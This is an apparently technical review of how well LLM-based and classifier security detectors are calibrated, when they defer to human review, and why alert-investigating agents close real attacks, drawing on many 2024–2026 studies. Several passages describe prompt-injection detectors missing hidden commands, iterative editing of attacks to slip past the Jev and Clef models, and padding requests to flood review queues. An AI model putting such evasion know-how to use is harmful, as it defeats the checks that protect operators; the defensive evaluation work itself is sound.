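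After correction, Qwen3-8B's direct verdict was almost as well calibrated as the classifier that used only extracted facts, but it was much worse at ranking malicious files above benign ones. The verdict's Brier score matches that of a calibrated detector that assigned every file a probability of either 24% or 76%. The classifier that used CLM-8B's embedding scored about the same as a calibrated detector that assigned only 3% or 97%. Both sets of probabilities can be accurate, but only 3% and 97% support a firm decision on most files.

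Recalibration can't close this gap because it keeps the files in the same order, apart from occasional ties. A benign file that scores above a malicious one before recalibration won't score below it afterwards. Improving discrimination, the ability to rank malicious files above benign ones, requires better evidence or a better readout.

A detector can also rank well and be badly calibrated. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted to take control of an AI application. One was Qwen2.5-7B, scored by the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". On documents with hidden commands, such as an instruction to reply in code, its AUROC was 0.91, yet it rated the attacks, on average, less than 1% likely to be injections. It missed 80.5% of them at a threshold that Biswas had set on simpler prompts. A lower threshold would have caught many more,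 but choosing one requires labelled examples of this kind of attack.

### Low averages that hide missed attacks

If a detector gives 1,000 files a 2% probability of being malicious and 20 of them are, it is perfectly calibrated on those files. But if all 20 are samples of one new password stealer, the detector gave every sample of that stealer a 98% probability of being harmless. The ECE doesn't show this because it is calculated only from the totals in each bin.

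Expected calibration error (ECE) becomes worse at revealing confidently missed attacks as attacks become rarer. Biswas proves that m such misses among N artifacts can add at most m/N to the ECE. Twenty misses can raise it by up to 0.02 among 1,000 files, but by no more than 0.002 among 10,000.

Biswas also found a real case in which a detector had a low ECE but gave attacks low probabilities. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters, scored 778 clean documents and 60 that contained planted scams or misinformation. Its ECE was 0.062, only slightly better than the 0.072 that a program answering 0% every time would have had on the same documents. It gave the 60 attacks an average probability of only about 9%, so the average gap between the stated probability and the truth was 0.907.

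The second number is worth reporting because it shows how the detector scores the artifacts that matter most, but it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. When attacks are rare and the evidence is weak, even a perfectly calibrated detector would give most attacks a low probability.

Biswas also found that when the three small detectors in the study missed an attack, they were at least 99% sure on average that the text was harmless. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a missed attack has to score below the alarm threshold, and Biswas had set the thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028. The detectors were therefore bound to be at least 97% sure about each miss.

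Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) did a similar study with web attacks, *Escalate or Close*. They inserted attacks into real browsing requests and withheld one type of attack at a time from training and recalibration. They tested ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier. When they withheld path traversal (attempts to reach files outside a website's folder), the model gave 37% to 60% of those attacks less than a 5% probability of being malicious, across ten training runs. When the training data included path traversal, the model caught 99.8% of these attacks at a false positive rate of about 5%.

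ModernBERT remained well calibrated on the attacks it had trained on, so the usual check would have missed the problem. Switching to temperature scaling or isotonic regression didn't solve it, because the recalibration data contained no examples of the withheld attack. Hosted decision models such as Jev gave at most 1.3% of the withheld attacks a probability that low. But these public attacks may have been in their training data, so the test doesn't show that they would handle a new type equally well.

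According to Basciano and colleagues, Liu's *Evaluating System One models for agent security decisions* (September 2026) tested Jev, Laya and other decision models and found that a low average calibration error can hide confident errors on particular groups of attacks. A useful calibration report therefore gives separate results for each type of attack, including the number of attacks that the detector confidently called benign.

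### What happens when malicious files are rare

Even a perfectly calibrated detector becomes miscalibrated if the base rate changes. Suppose a test set has 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files, and the detector gives 1,900 of the malicious files and 100 of the benign ones a 95% probability of being malicious. That probability is correct, since 1,900 of those 2,000 files are malicious. If the detector then runs on 10,000 new files, of which 100 are malicious, and nothing else differs, 19 malicious and 99 benign files will get the same score. Only 19 of those 118 files, or 16%, are malicious, although the detector still reports 95%.

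The correction is simple if both base rates are known. For a detector calibrated on equal numbers of malicious and benign files, it is

corrected p = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

where r is the new base rate. (For any other test set, first divide r by the test set's malicious share and 1 − r by its benign share.) The table shows how much a change in r matters.

| Probability in a half-malicious test | 10% malicious | 1% malicious | 0.1% malicious |
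|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 16% | 2% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

If a detector is calibrated on a test set that is half malicious, but only one file in 1,000 is malicious in use, a score of 99.9% means the file has an even chance of being malicious. Correcting the scores for this difference doesn't change the order of the files, so it doesn't improve detection, but it lets the operator read a score as the probability that a file is malicious.

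Test sets with too many attacks distort calibration scores in the opposite direction. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 0.541 for Jev on 47,611 texts, 88.2% of which were prompt injections. This is one of the worst published results for a decision model, but the scores on the separate datasets are very different.

| Dataset | Texts | Share that are attacks | Jev's ECE |
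|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 36,128 | 99.9% | 0.660 |
| PIDS-Bench | 10,868 | 49.5% | 0.167 |
| TensorTrust | 526 | 100% | 0.204 |
| NotInject | 89 | 0% | 0.045 |

About three quarters of the texts came from BIPIA, so the overall figure mostly reflects that one dataset. On PIDS-Bench, where about half the texts were attacks, Jev's ECE was close to its result in the phishing comparison. Jev gave the attacks it missed an average probability of 16%. Its developer hasn't disclosed whether Jev's probabilities are based on equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. If they are, correcting for the 88.2% base rate of attacks would raise 16% to about 59%. Some of the apparent miscalibration may therefore come from the unusual mix of texts, but not all of it, because an ECE of 0.167 on a balanced dataset is still poor.

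GPT-5.5 did better in the same test, with an ECE of 0.221 for the probabilities it wrote. But always answering 88.2% would have given a better Brier score (0.10) than GPT-5.5 (0.16) or Jev (0.44). Both models were much better than a constant answer at ranking the texts, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.87.

Lan and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, fitted on a separate sample. It reduced the ECE of the larger Prompt Guard 2 from 0.821 to 0.571, but the classifier still missed the same 39,119 attacks at the 50% threshold because the method can't move a probability across it. GPT-5.5's ECE rose from 0.221 to 0.269, although its log loss, an error measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, improved. Recalibration can improve one measure while worsening another, particularly when the new data differs from the sample used for fitting.

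Combining datasets can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a test of whether Jev could detect failures of AI alignment. Jev's ECE was 0.047 on all the benchmarks combined, but the median across individual benchmarks was 0.168. Its average probability was too high for some base rates and too low for others, and these errors cancelled out in the combined figure.

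Operators seldom know the true base rate. An operator who assumes that 1% of files are malicious will convert a 95% score to 16%, but if the true share is 0.1%, the correct figure is 2%. Labelling a random sample of recent artifacts gives a better estimate, though the sample has to be large if malicious ones are rare.

The correction also assumes that malicious and benign artifacts look the same as they did in the test, which may not be true. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that Jev assigned an attack probability above 50% to at least 96% of each type of attack in their main data, but also to 91.8% of the harmless requests in an older, synthetic dataset. Adjusting for the base rate can't correct that error, so an operator would need labelled harmless requests from the new source to recalibrate the scores.

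## When a detector should decline to decide

Even with a well-calibrated probability that a file is malicious, a security team still has to choose whether to close it as benign, flag it as malicious, or have the detector abstain and pass it to a person or a more expensive tool. The best choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### A rule based on three costs

Suppose a missed malicious file costs 10,000 on average, a false alarm costs 200 and a review costs 20. If p is the probability that a file is malicious, the expected cost is 10,000 × p for closing it as benign and 200 × (1 − p) for flagging it.

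| p | Close | Flag | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 199.80 | 20 | Close |
| 0.02 | 200 | 196 | 20 | Review |
| 0.50 | 5,000 | 100 | 20 | Review |
| 0.95 | 9,500 | 10 | 20 | Flag |

Suppose a miss costs 10,000, a false alarm costs 200 and a review costs 20, and p is the probability that closing the file would be a miss. Closing the file has an expected cost of 10,000 × p, which is below the cost of review when p is below 0.002. Flagging it has an expected cost of 200 × (1 − p), which is below the cost of review when p is above 0.90. Between 0.002 and 0.90, the team should review the file. With other costs, the lower limit is the review cost divided by the cost of a miss, and the upper limit is 1 minus the review cost divided by the cost of a false alarm.

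Review saves the most money when p is about 0.02, where closing and flagging both cost nearly 200. When p is 0.50, it saves only 80. A team that can't review every file in the range therefore shouldn't start with those where p is closest to 0.50.

This calculation assumes reviewers are always right. If they missed one malicious file in ten, a review would cost 20 + 1,000 × p, and flagging would become the cheapest option once p exceeded 0.15, rather than 0.90.

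The rule also depends on p being accurate near the lower limit. Suppose a detector gives each of 1,000 files a 0.1% probability of being malicious, but 20 of them are malicious. The team closes them all, expecting a cost of 10 per file. The 20 misses cost 200,000, while reviewing all 1,000 files would have cost 20,000. The stated probability was off by 1.9 percentage points, and the same error at 50% wouldn't have changed the decision.

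Checking probabilities this low takes a lot of labelled data. A team that rechecked 1,500 closed files and found no malware could only just conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.2% of such files are malicious.

### Offering an "unknown" label

The easiest way to let a model abstain is to allow "unknown" as an answer. Choi did this, but the models hardly used it. Six models gave 3,582 direct verdicts on benign programs, and at most six were "unknown". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65 benign programs and answered "unknown" for none.

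Failure to abstain seems to be a general problem with language models. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical question answering, cites research by Kirichenko and colleagues showing that frontier models almost never abstain when they should and that training them to reason makes this worse.

An "unknown" label helps only if somebody follows it up. Choi counted the label as no alert, which is right for a system that lets such files through but too harsh for one that sends them to an analyst.

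### Two thresholds

The operator can instead use the detector's score to decide when it should abstain. Basciano and colleagues set two thresholds for each detector. The detector calls files scoring below the lower threshold benign and files scoring above the upper one malicious, and defers the rest. Coverage is the share of files the detector decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those files. They chose the pair of thresholds with the highest coverage at a selective risk of 1% on validation files, giving equal weight to malicious and benign files, and then applied the pair to the test files.

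| Detector | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| CLM-8B, embedding and 32 answers | 93.98% | 1.56% |
| CLM-8B, classifier on the embedding | 92.36% | 1.32% |
| Extracted facts, no language model | 74.81% | 1.49% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, direct verdict | 16.01% | 3.10% |
| decider-2b, direct verdict | 4.60% | 3.63% |
| CLM-8B, Qwen3-8B and Kev-0.8B, direct verdicts | No thresholds met the target | – |

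Without deferral, the classifier on CLM-8B's embedding missed 9.1% of the malware and flagged 1.1% of the benign files, an average error of 5.1%. Deferring about one file in thirteen cut the average error to 1.32%, although some of the improvement came from moving the thresholds. For three of the five direct verdicts, malicious and benign files were so mixed, even at the ends of the scale, that no pair of thresholds would work.

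All five detectors with usable thresholds exceeded the 1% target on the test files. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes this way of choosing thresholds as taking the highest coverage at which the measured risk stays within a limit. But it only controls the risk measured on the validation files, so thresholds that just meet a target there will often miss it on new files.

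A selective risk of about 1% is also less impressive when malware is rare. Suppose the classifier had the same coverage and error rate for malicious and benign files, and ran on 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious. It would correctly flag about 91 malicious files and wrongly flag about 121 benign ones. It would defer 764 files, only about eight of them malicious.

### Disagreement between models or runs

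A detector can also defer whenever several verdicts disagree. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) used this method to classify the mistakes language models make with threat reports. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Llama 4 model each labelled a case, saw the other models' labels and then labelled it again. People checked every case where the models disagreed or a label changed between rounds.

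Declining to decide when votes disagree catches unstable verdicts but not shared mistakes. In *Unanimously Wrong*, 100 of 746 unanimous votes on a set of medical questions were wrong, and a rule based on disagreement would have accepted all 100. Similarly, *Typed Decision Models* notes that sending difficult cases to a stronger model corrects few errors when that model makes the same ones.

Kisielewicz and colleagues tested whether disagreement between answers adds anything to an ordinary confidence score. They asked six decision models four versions of the same question about each web request, and sent a request to review if its score was high or the four answers were far apart. For all six models, this caught fewer attacks of withheld types than the score alone did when the same share of benign requests went to review. Combining two different models didn't help significantly either. An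 extra signal uses up review capacity, so it helps only if it catches more attacks than the score would with the same capacity.

### Training a judge to supply the confidence

Khanna and colleagues took their confidence figures from a separately trained judge because a reasoning model's label probability is nearly always close to 100%. They work at CrowdStrike, which sells security products, and wrote their prompts for its assistant, Charlotte AI, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

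The researchers began with the classifier, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, which reads Windows alerts. An automatic optimiser rewrote its prompt many times, raising accuracy on validation alerts from 62.0% to 87.5%. But the most accurate prompt relied on rigid cut-offs, such as calling an alert benign if the file's prevalence was at least 70. The researchers thought such rules would produce unhelpful explanations and unreliable confidence, so they penalised rigid prompts and settled for one with 72.0% accuracy.

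The researchers then used self-training. The model wrote out its reasoning for training alerts, with extra attention to difficult ones, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct labels. When it got an alert wrong, they gave the original model the correct label and asked it to write an analysis supporting it. A larger Nemotron model filtered out analyses that revealed the answer had been supplied. After 25 rounds, accuracy was 81.7%.

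The classifier's last training stage was reinforcement learning. The model made 16 attempts at each alert and received a reward of 1 for a correct label in the required format, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy reached 87.7% on a sample of validation alerts and 82.6% on alerts from the later test week.

To train the judge, the researchers had the classifier analyse every training alert four times at temperature 1, then marked each attempt as right or wrong. They used these marks to fine-tune the judge. If a and b are the log-probabilities the judge gives to "correct" and "incorrect", the probability that the label is correct is

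p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The untrained judge's scores bunched around 0.731, which is what the formula gives when a and b differ by 1. Analysts wanted 98% of automatically closed alerts to be benign, and because the scores were so close together, the system closed no alerts.

The researchers don't explain why the difference was always about 1. The untrained judge may have had a bias that hardly depended on the alert. But the formula also returns 0.731 if someone enters probabilities of 1 and 0 instead of log-probabilities, so a processing error could also explain the pattern. In that case, the untrained judge's real scores might have been more useful. The trained judge's scores go up to at least 0.99, so they can't have had this problem.

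The next table shows results from the test week, with thresholds chosen on earlier alerts.

| Classifier | Judge | Benign alerts closed | Closed alerts that were benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompt only | Untrained | 0% | – |
| Fully trained | Untrained | 0% | – |
| Optimised prompt only | Trained | 39.2% | 88.7% |
| With self-training | Trained | 52.2% | 90.8% |
| With reinforcement learning | Trained | 61.6% | 92.1% |
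| With both | Trained | 64.8% | 90.8% |

Training the judge raised the share of benign alerts closed from zero to 39.2%, and training the classifier added another 25.6 points. But in the test week, none of these systems met the target of 98% of closed alerts being benign. If 2% of closed alerts are malicious, closing them costs less on average than reviewing them only if a missed attack costs less than 50 reviews. With the full system, 9.2% of closed alerts were malicious, so a missed attack would have to cost less than 11 reviews.

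The number of missed attacks could be large. Khanna and colleagues' results on a sample of 1,000 test alerts imply that about 39% were benign. If the same share of all 42,686 alerts in the test week were benign, the full system would have closed about 11,900 alerts, about 1,100 of them malicious. They recommend continued monitoring and periodic recalibration, but the system would keep closing alerts at the old threshold until someone noticed that accuracy had fallen.

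The researchers also tested general-purpose models on the 1,000 alerts. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate at 66.6%, but it caught only 47.0% of the malicious ones. It had been given no labelled alerts from this SOC, so the comparison mostly shows the value of local training data.

### Guarantees and what they assume

Conformal methods choose thresholds with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a team has 999 known attacks and wants to close at most 5% of future ones. It sorts the known attacks by score and sets the lower threshold at the 50th lowest. If a new attack comes from the same source as the known ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

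The guarantee that the detector closes at most 5% of attacks holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one. However, it is an average over all attacks, so the detector may close more than 5% of some types. It also doesn't limit the share of closed items that are attacks.

The main assumption, exchangeability, is that known and new attacks could swap places without changing the statistics. A new type of attack breaks this assumption. Kisielewicz and colleagues set a 5% limit using known attacks, then tested types they had withheld, including path traversal and attacks on Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library.

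| Model | Known attacks closed | Path traversal closed | Log4Shell closed | Benign requests escalated or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.3% | 2% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Clef | 3.5% | 9% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Clef-flash | 5.9% | 5% | 5% | 32.6% |
| ModernBERT | 1.2% | 65% | 43% | 0.9% |

ModernBERT stayed well within the limit on known attacks but far exceeded it on the withheld ones. Clef-flash stayed near the limit on both withheld types, but only by escalating or flagging almost a third of benign requests.

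Attackers can also break the assumption on purpose. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) shows that a threshold set on unaltered data can lose all its protection when an attacker edits an attack to lower its score.

Kisielewicz and colleagues tested a simple rule that escalates requests above a single threshold. They repeatedly edited attacks, using the model's own probability as a guide. Within 300 queries per attack, they got 43% of 99 attacks past Jev. When they resubmitted the successful versions, Jev escalated them 60% of the time because its answers vary. They got 26% of 72 attacks past Clef within 150 queries, and those attacks got through every time because Clef's answers don't vary.

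### A guarantee that a detector can meet by doing nothing

A limit on wrong automatic decisions has another weakness. As Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, points out, a detector that defers everything always satisfies it. The share of all alerts that the detector gets wrong is

risk = share decided × error rate on those decisions

With a 5% limit, a detector could decide 5% of alerts and get every one of them wrong.

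Li tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three datasets of network attacks. The models had to name the attack technique, and the system deferred an alert unless exactly one technique passed the conformal threshold. Across four risk limits, the system stayed within the limit in all five repetitions for 65 of the 72 combinations of model, dataset and limit. At the 5% limit, it labelled 83.4% of alerts correctly on average without human help. All the alerts were real attacks, so the test doesn't show how well the method separates attacks from harmless activity.

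The guarantee can mean little when the system defers most alerts. With Gemma-2 9B on the RT-IoT2022 dataset, the system labelled 6.3% of alerts correctly and 3.6% wrongly, and deferred the rest. The wrong labels stayed within the 5% limit but made up more than a third of the system's decisions.

Li proposes requiring a minimum share of automatic decisions as well. If a detector decides at least half of the alerts and gets at most 5% of all alerts wrong, its error rate on those decisions can't exceed 10%. Sixteen of the 18 combinations of model and dataset met this standard.

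Low coverage sometimes comes from the choice of threshold rather than from the model. For Gemma-2 9B on another dataset, choosing a different threshold without looking at the test labels raised the share of automatic decisions from 55% to about 60% while keeping the risk below 5%. For Mistral 7B on the same dataset, no threshold that met this risk limit would have raised the share above 38%.

### When nearly everything goes to review

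Lan and colleagues found an extreme case of over-deferral in prompt-injection detection. Jev classified the texts it was most confident about and sent the rest to GPT-5.5. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send 92.55% of all texts to GPT-5.5. When the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 replaced Jev, the shares were 91.89% and 92.45%.

Even then, the system with Jev blocked 45.84% of harmless texts. The researchers had set GPT-5.5's threshold to avoid misses above all, and it had wrongly flagged 98.6% of the harmless calibration texts. Jev also saved almost no time, with an average of 3.885 seconds per text compared with 3.890 seconds for GPT-5.5 alone.

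Lan and colleagues also assigned a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a miss and 0.5 to a review. The system with Jev averaged a penalty of 1.35 per text. Blocking every text without reading it would have averaged only 0.12, because just 11.8% of the texts were harmless. With so many attacks, the test set isn't a realistic basis for deciding what to review. The 92.55% also comes from the test labels, which an operator wouldn't have. The result is still a useful warning that deferral does little to reduce the penalty when the first model is often confidently wrong, but it doesn't mean that detectors generally need to defer nine files in ten.

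### What too much abstention does to the queue

The cost rule at the start of this section assigns every review a cost of 20, however many files are waiting. Lykouris and Weng argue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) that this fails when reviewers are overloaded. Each extra item then delays the others, and in security an attack can continue while its alert waits.

A team with limited review capacity can raise the review cost in the rule until the number of deferred files fits that capacity. At a cost of 100, for example, review has the lowest expected cost only for probabilities between 0.01 and 0.50. The team then reviews the files for which review saves the most, and the detector decides the rest. A fixed band doesn't adjust to capacity, so if a software update makes thousands of harmless files look unusual, they all go to review.

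Lykouris and Weng note that people review only the items the algorithm selects for them. A security team in this position gets no labels for the files its detector closes, so it won't discover threats that the detector confidently missed by working through the queue. The team would also need to review a random sample of closed files.

Kisielewicz and colleagues limit the queue directly by fixing the share of benign requests that may go to review. A stricter limit also reduces the share of attacks escalated. At a 5% limit, Jev and Clef escalated at least 97.6% of every withheld attack type. At 0.1%, Jev escalated between 82% and 97% across attack types, and Clef between 68% and 91%. For a service with ten million benign requests a day, the stricter limit means reviewing about 10,000 of them a day instead of 500,000.

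Attackers can also fill the queue, since a limit set using ordinary traffic doesn't hold for requests designed to look suspicious. When the researchers added about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters to benign requests, Clef escalated 97% of them. A review system that can handle ten requests per second could cope with about 200 ordinary requests per second, but about ten padded ones per second would fill it. Blocking all requests of that length would stop the attack but also block 7% of the legitimate requests in the researchers' recordings.

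## Why alert-investigating agents close real attacks

Sending difficult alerts to a person only works if the agent can identify them. When an agent closes the alert for a real attack, the alert leaves the queue, and often nobody looks at it again.

An alert rarely contains enough information for a verdict. It may record only that a web server returned an error or that someone logged in. The agent therefore chooses a search of the stored logs, such as one for all alerts from the same computer in the surrounding hour, and a tool returns any matching records. The agent then either searches again or gives its verdict. Its only evidence beyond the alert is what its chosen searches return.

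### Five methods that missed at least 40% of attacks

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system, and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from attacks. GPT-4.1 received one alert at a time. It could list related alerts, look up an address or user name, count alerts, and search for unusual patterns. The researchers compared five ways of organising the investigation:

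- Direct prompting allows up to three tool calls, followed by a verdict.
- ReAct allows up to five, with each result guiding the next search.
- Self-consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict.
- Chain-of-Verification investigates, writes questions to check its verdict, answers them and then revises.

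Some of the counts in this table are calculated from the paper's reported rates.

| Method | Attacks missed | Benign alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and did worst.

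Majority voting nearly eliminated false alarms but missed more than half of the attacks, because single runs tended to dismiss many of them. The five methods often missed different attacks. A team that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks (88.4%), but would also have raised 143 false alarms.

### Treating an empty search as proof of innocence

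ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For direct prompting, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. On benign alerts, no method's dismissal rate differed by more than 2.8 percentage points between the two cases.

An empty result shows only that nothing matched that search. In a later test, an agent investigated an alert triggered by an attacker who was guessing the names of folders on a website. The agent searched for the folder path in the alert, but the attacker had tried each path only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The agent then dismissed the alert. A search for the attacker's network address might have revealed the other guesses.

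Across the five methods, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in dismissal. In 211 of them (18.4%), the alert was a real attack. Attacks made up 18.0% of all the alerts, so finding no records was almost no evidence that an alert was benign. The agents were right in the other 937 cases because most alerts are benign. Dismissing alerts when no records are found can therefore look sound to anyone who checks only overall accuracy.

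In 391 of the 602 missed attacks, the agent had found some records and dismissed the alert anyway, so empty searches don't explain every miss. Attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. But on the 120 attack alerts where both methods found records, ReAct escalated 79 and direct prompting escalated a similar number, 85. ReAct found no records much more often than direct prompting, which helps explain why it missed more attacks overall.

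Sometimes a search returns nothing because the tool couldn't interpret the query. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) studied this problem in commercial data services. One service returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error message. In tests of twelve models, 94 runs ended with an empty result. The models tried another value in only 11 of those runs and never recovered the missing data. In 41% of the 94, they told the user that no such records existed.

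Li and colleagues didn't test security tools, and they are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services. But log searches also depend on exact field names and values, so the same thing could happen in a SOC. Simply listing the accepted values in the tool's machine-readable description cut failures on the worst field from 88 out of 88 attempts to none out of 89. When a search returns nothing, the researchers also suggest repeating it without the filter to see whether the filter was the problem.

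### Reviews that broke correct verdicts

Self-Refine, in which a model reviews its own output, corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong.

| | Attacks caught, before → after review | Benign alerts escalated, before → after review |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 116 → 110 | 8 → 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 121 → 67 | 16 → 69 |

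Without the review, both methods would have had a higher F1 than ReAct. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving a new record, so it was reinterpreting evidence it had already read. Its original reasoning was also still in the prompt, where it could influence the review.

None of the five methods required a more thorough investigation before dismissal either. Dismissal should require more evidence than escalation, because a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm. The agents made about as many tool calls before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and with four of the five methods they had found fewer records before dismissing. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Some of that gap is expected, since an agent that finds suspicious records is more likely to escalate.

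### A proposal, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these faults. It divides the work between three model roles:

1. An investigator chooses the searches. Ordinary software runs them and records each result in a shared log, which distinguishes a search that failed from one that found nothing. After at most five searches, the investigator must commit to a proposed verdict and cite its evidence.
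2. A challenger sees the proposal and the evidence but not the investigator's private reasoning. It looks for contradictions and for missing evidence that could change the verdict.
3. A judge weighs both sides. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs either a positive innocent explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. Otherwise it can order another round, up to a total of three.

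In one case, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The investigator proposed escalating the alert with 95% confidence because the logins looked automated. The challenger objected that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly dismissed the alert.

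With GPT-4.1 and the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attacks (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% a perfect agent would have escalated, while the five earlier methods escalated 8.5% to 14.0%. Only 12 of AIDA's 230 escalations were benign. It cost about $0.11 per alert, roughly the same as Chain-of-Verification.

The investigator found the extra attacks before the roles debated. The judge overturned 31 of its proposals, all of which would have escalated benign alerts. The judge never turned a dismissal into an escalation or ordered a second round, so the investigator's proposals had already missed only seven attacks. The other two roles reduced the false alarms from 43 to 12.

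A smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, supports this interpretation. The researchers removed one or two roles at a time. The counts are again calculated from reported rates.

| Roles | Attacks caught | Benign alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger (challenger decides) | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
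| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The investigator alone caught as many attacks as the full system while using less than a fifth of the tokens. The only statistically clear difference in F1 was between the full system and the version without a judge.

The investigator's prompt may help explain why it did so much better than direct prompting. The prompt includes instructions to treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and to try other searches when the first ones find little. It also states that a lack of supporting events is not evidence that an alert is benign, and that for scans the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack. The experiments don't separate the effect of these instructions from that of the new structure, so adding a few sentences to a simpler agent's prompt might achieve much of the gain.

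Accuracy also depends heavily on the underlying model. In the 300-alert test, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.95. Gemma4 31B caught every attack, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were benign. GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attacks, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 91%.

### Nearly all the attacks were two kinds of scan

Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from guessing folder names and 94 from scanning WordPress, a website publishing system, for vulnerabilities. AIDA missed only three of these 220 but four of the other five: all three alerts from scans for network services and one of two from an attacker gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they give no reason to expect AIDA to catch other attacks as reliably as it catches web scans.

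The benchmark also has a shortcut. In the sample, two Wazuh rules, both about web requests that the server rejected as errors, produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, better than any of the agents. Nobody could have relied on this in advance, but an agent that is generally suspicious of web errors will do well here. The researchers also adjusted AIDA's prompts using 170 other alerts from the same attack scenario.

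The five earlier methods could have used the same easy pattern but still missed at least 40.4% of the attacks, so the benchmark is better evidence that they are weak than that AIDA is strong.

A second scenario from the same family of datasets included password cracking, data theft and the upload of a web shell, a script that lets an attacker control a server. Of its 337 alerts, 20 came from attacks. With its prompts unchanged, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and raised two false alarms. The one it missed was the folder-guessing case described above. This result is encouraging, but a sample of 20 attack alerts leaves a lot of uncertainty.

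### Four models that flagged no attacks from a summary

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov of the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found what looks like an even larger benefit from structure. They took two 30-minute periods of logs from one web server, a quiet one and one in which an attacker scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to break in. They invented a vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", and ran four models 100 times on each period.

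In the baseline, the model received the alert and a summary of network events, including the most frequent warnings and addresses. In the structured workflow, it first chose up to four ready-made database queries, optionally wrote one of its own, and searched the text logs for keywords. A second call to the same model summarised the results, and a third either gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requested one more round.

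| Model | Attack flagged, summary only | Attack called uncertain, summary only | Attack flagged, workflow | Quiet period called benign, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 65% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 81% | 52% |

No model flagged the attack from the summary alone. About two thirds of the answers were "uncertain" according to Eilertsen and colleagues' table, although they write that all four models called the attack benign. An uncertain verdict can still send the alert to an analyst. Only Gemma, which called everything benign, would have closed the attack every time.

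In the experiment described in Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, the workflow could search the login records, where it found 286 failed attempts on one account, while the baseline summary covered only network events. "Uncertain" was arguably the right answer for a model that couldn't look further. The article credits the improvement almost entirely to structure, on the grounds that the models had "the same alert and the same data". Because the data differed, the experiment shows that access to the logs helps, but it can't show how much the fixed sequence of steps adds.

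The 93% average detection rate also comes from repeated runs on a single attack, so it measures how consistently the models recognised that attack and gives little idea of how many others they would catch. The workflow raised only two false alarms in 400 runs on the quiet period, but GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time, so it would have saved an analyst no work on benign alerts.

### Finding the evidence and judging it

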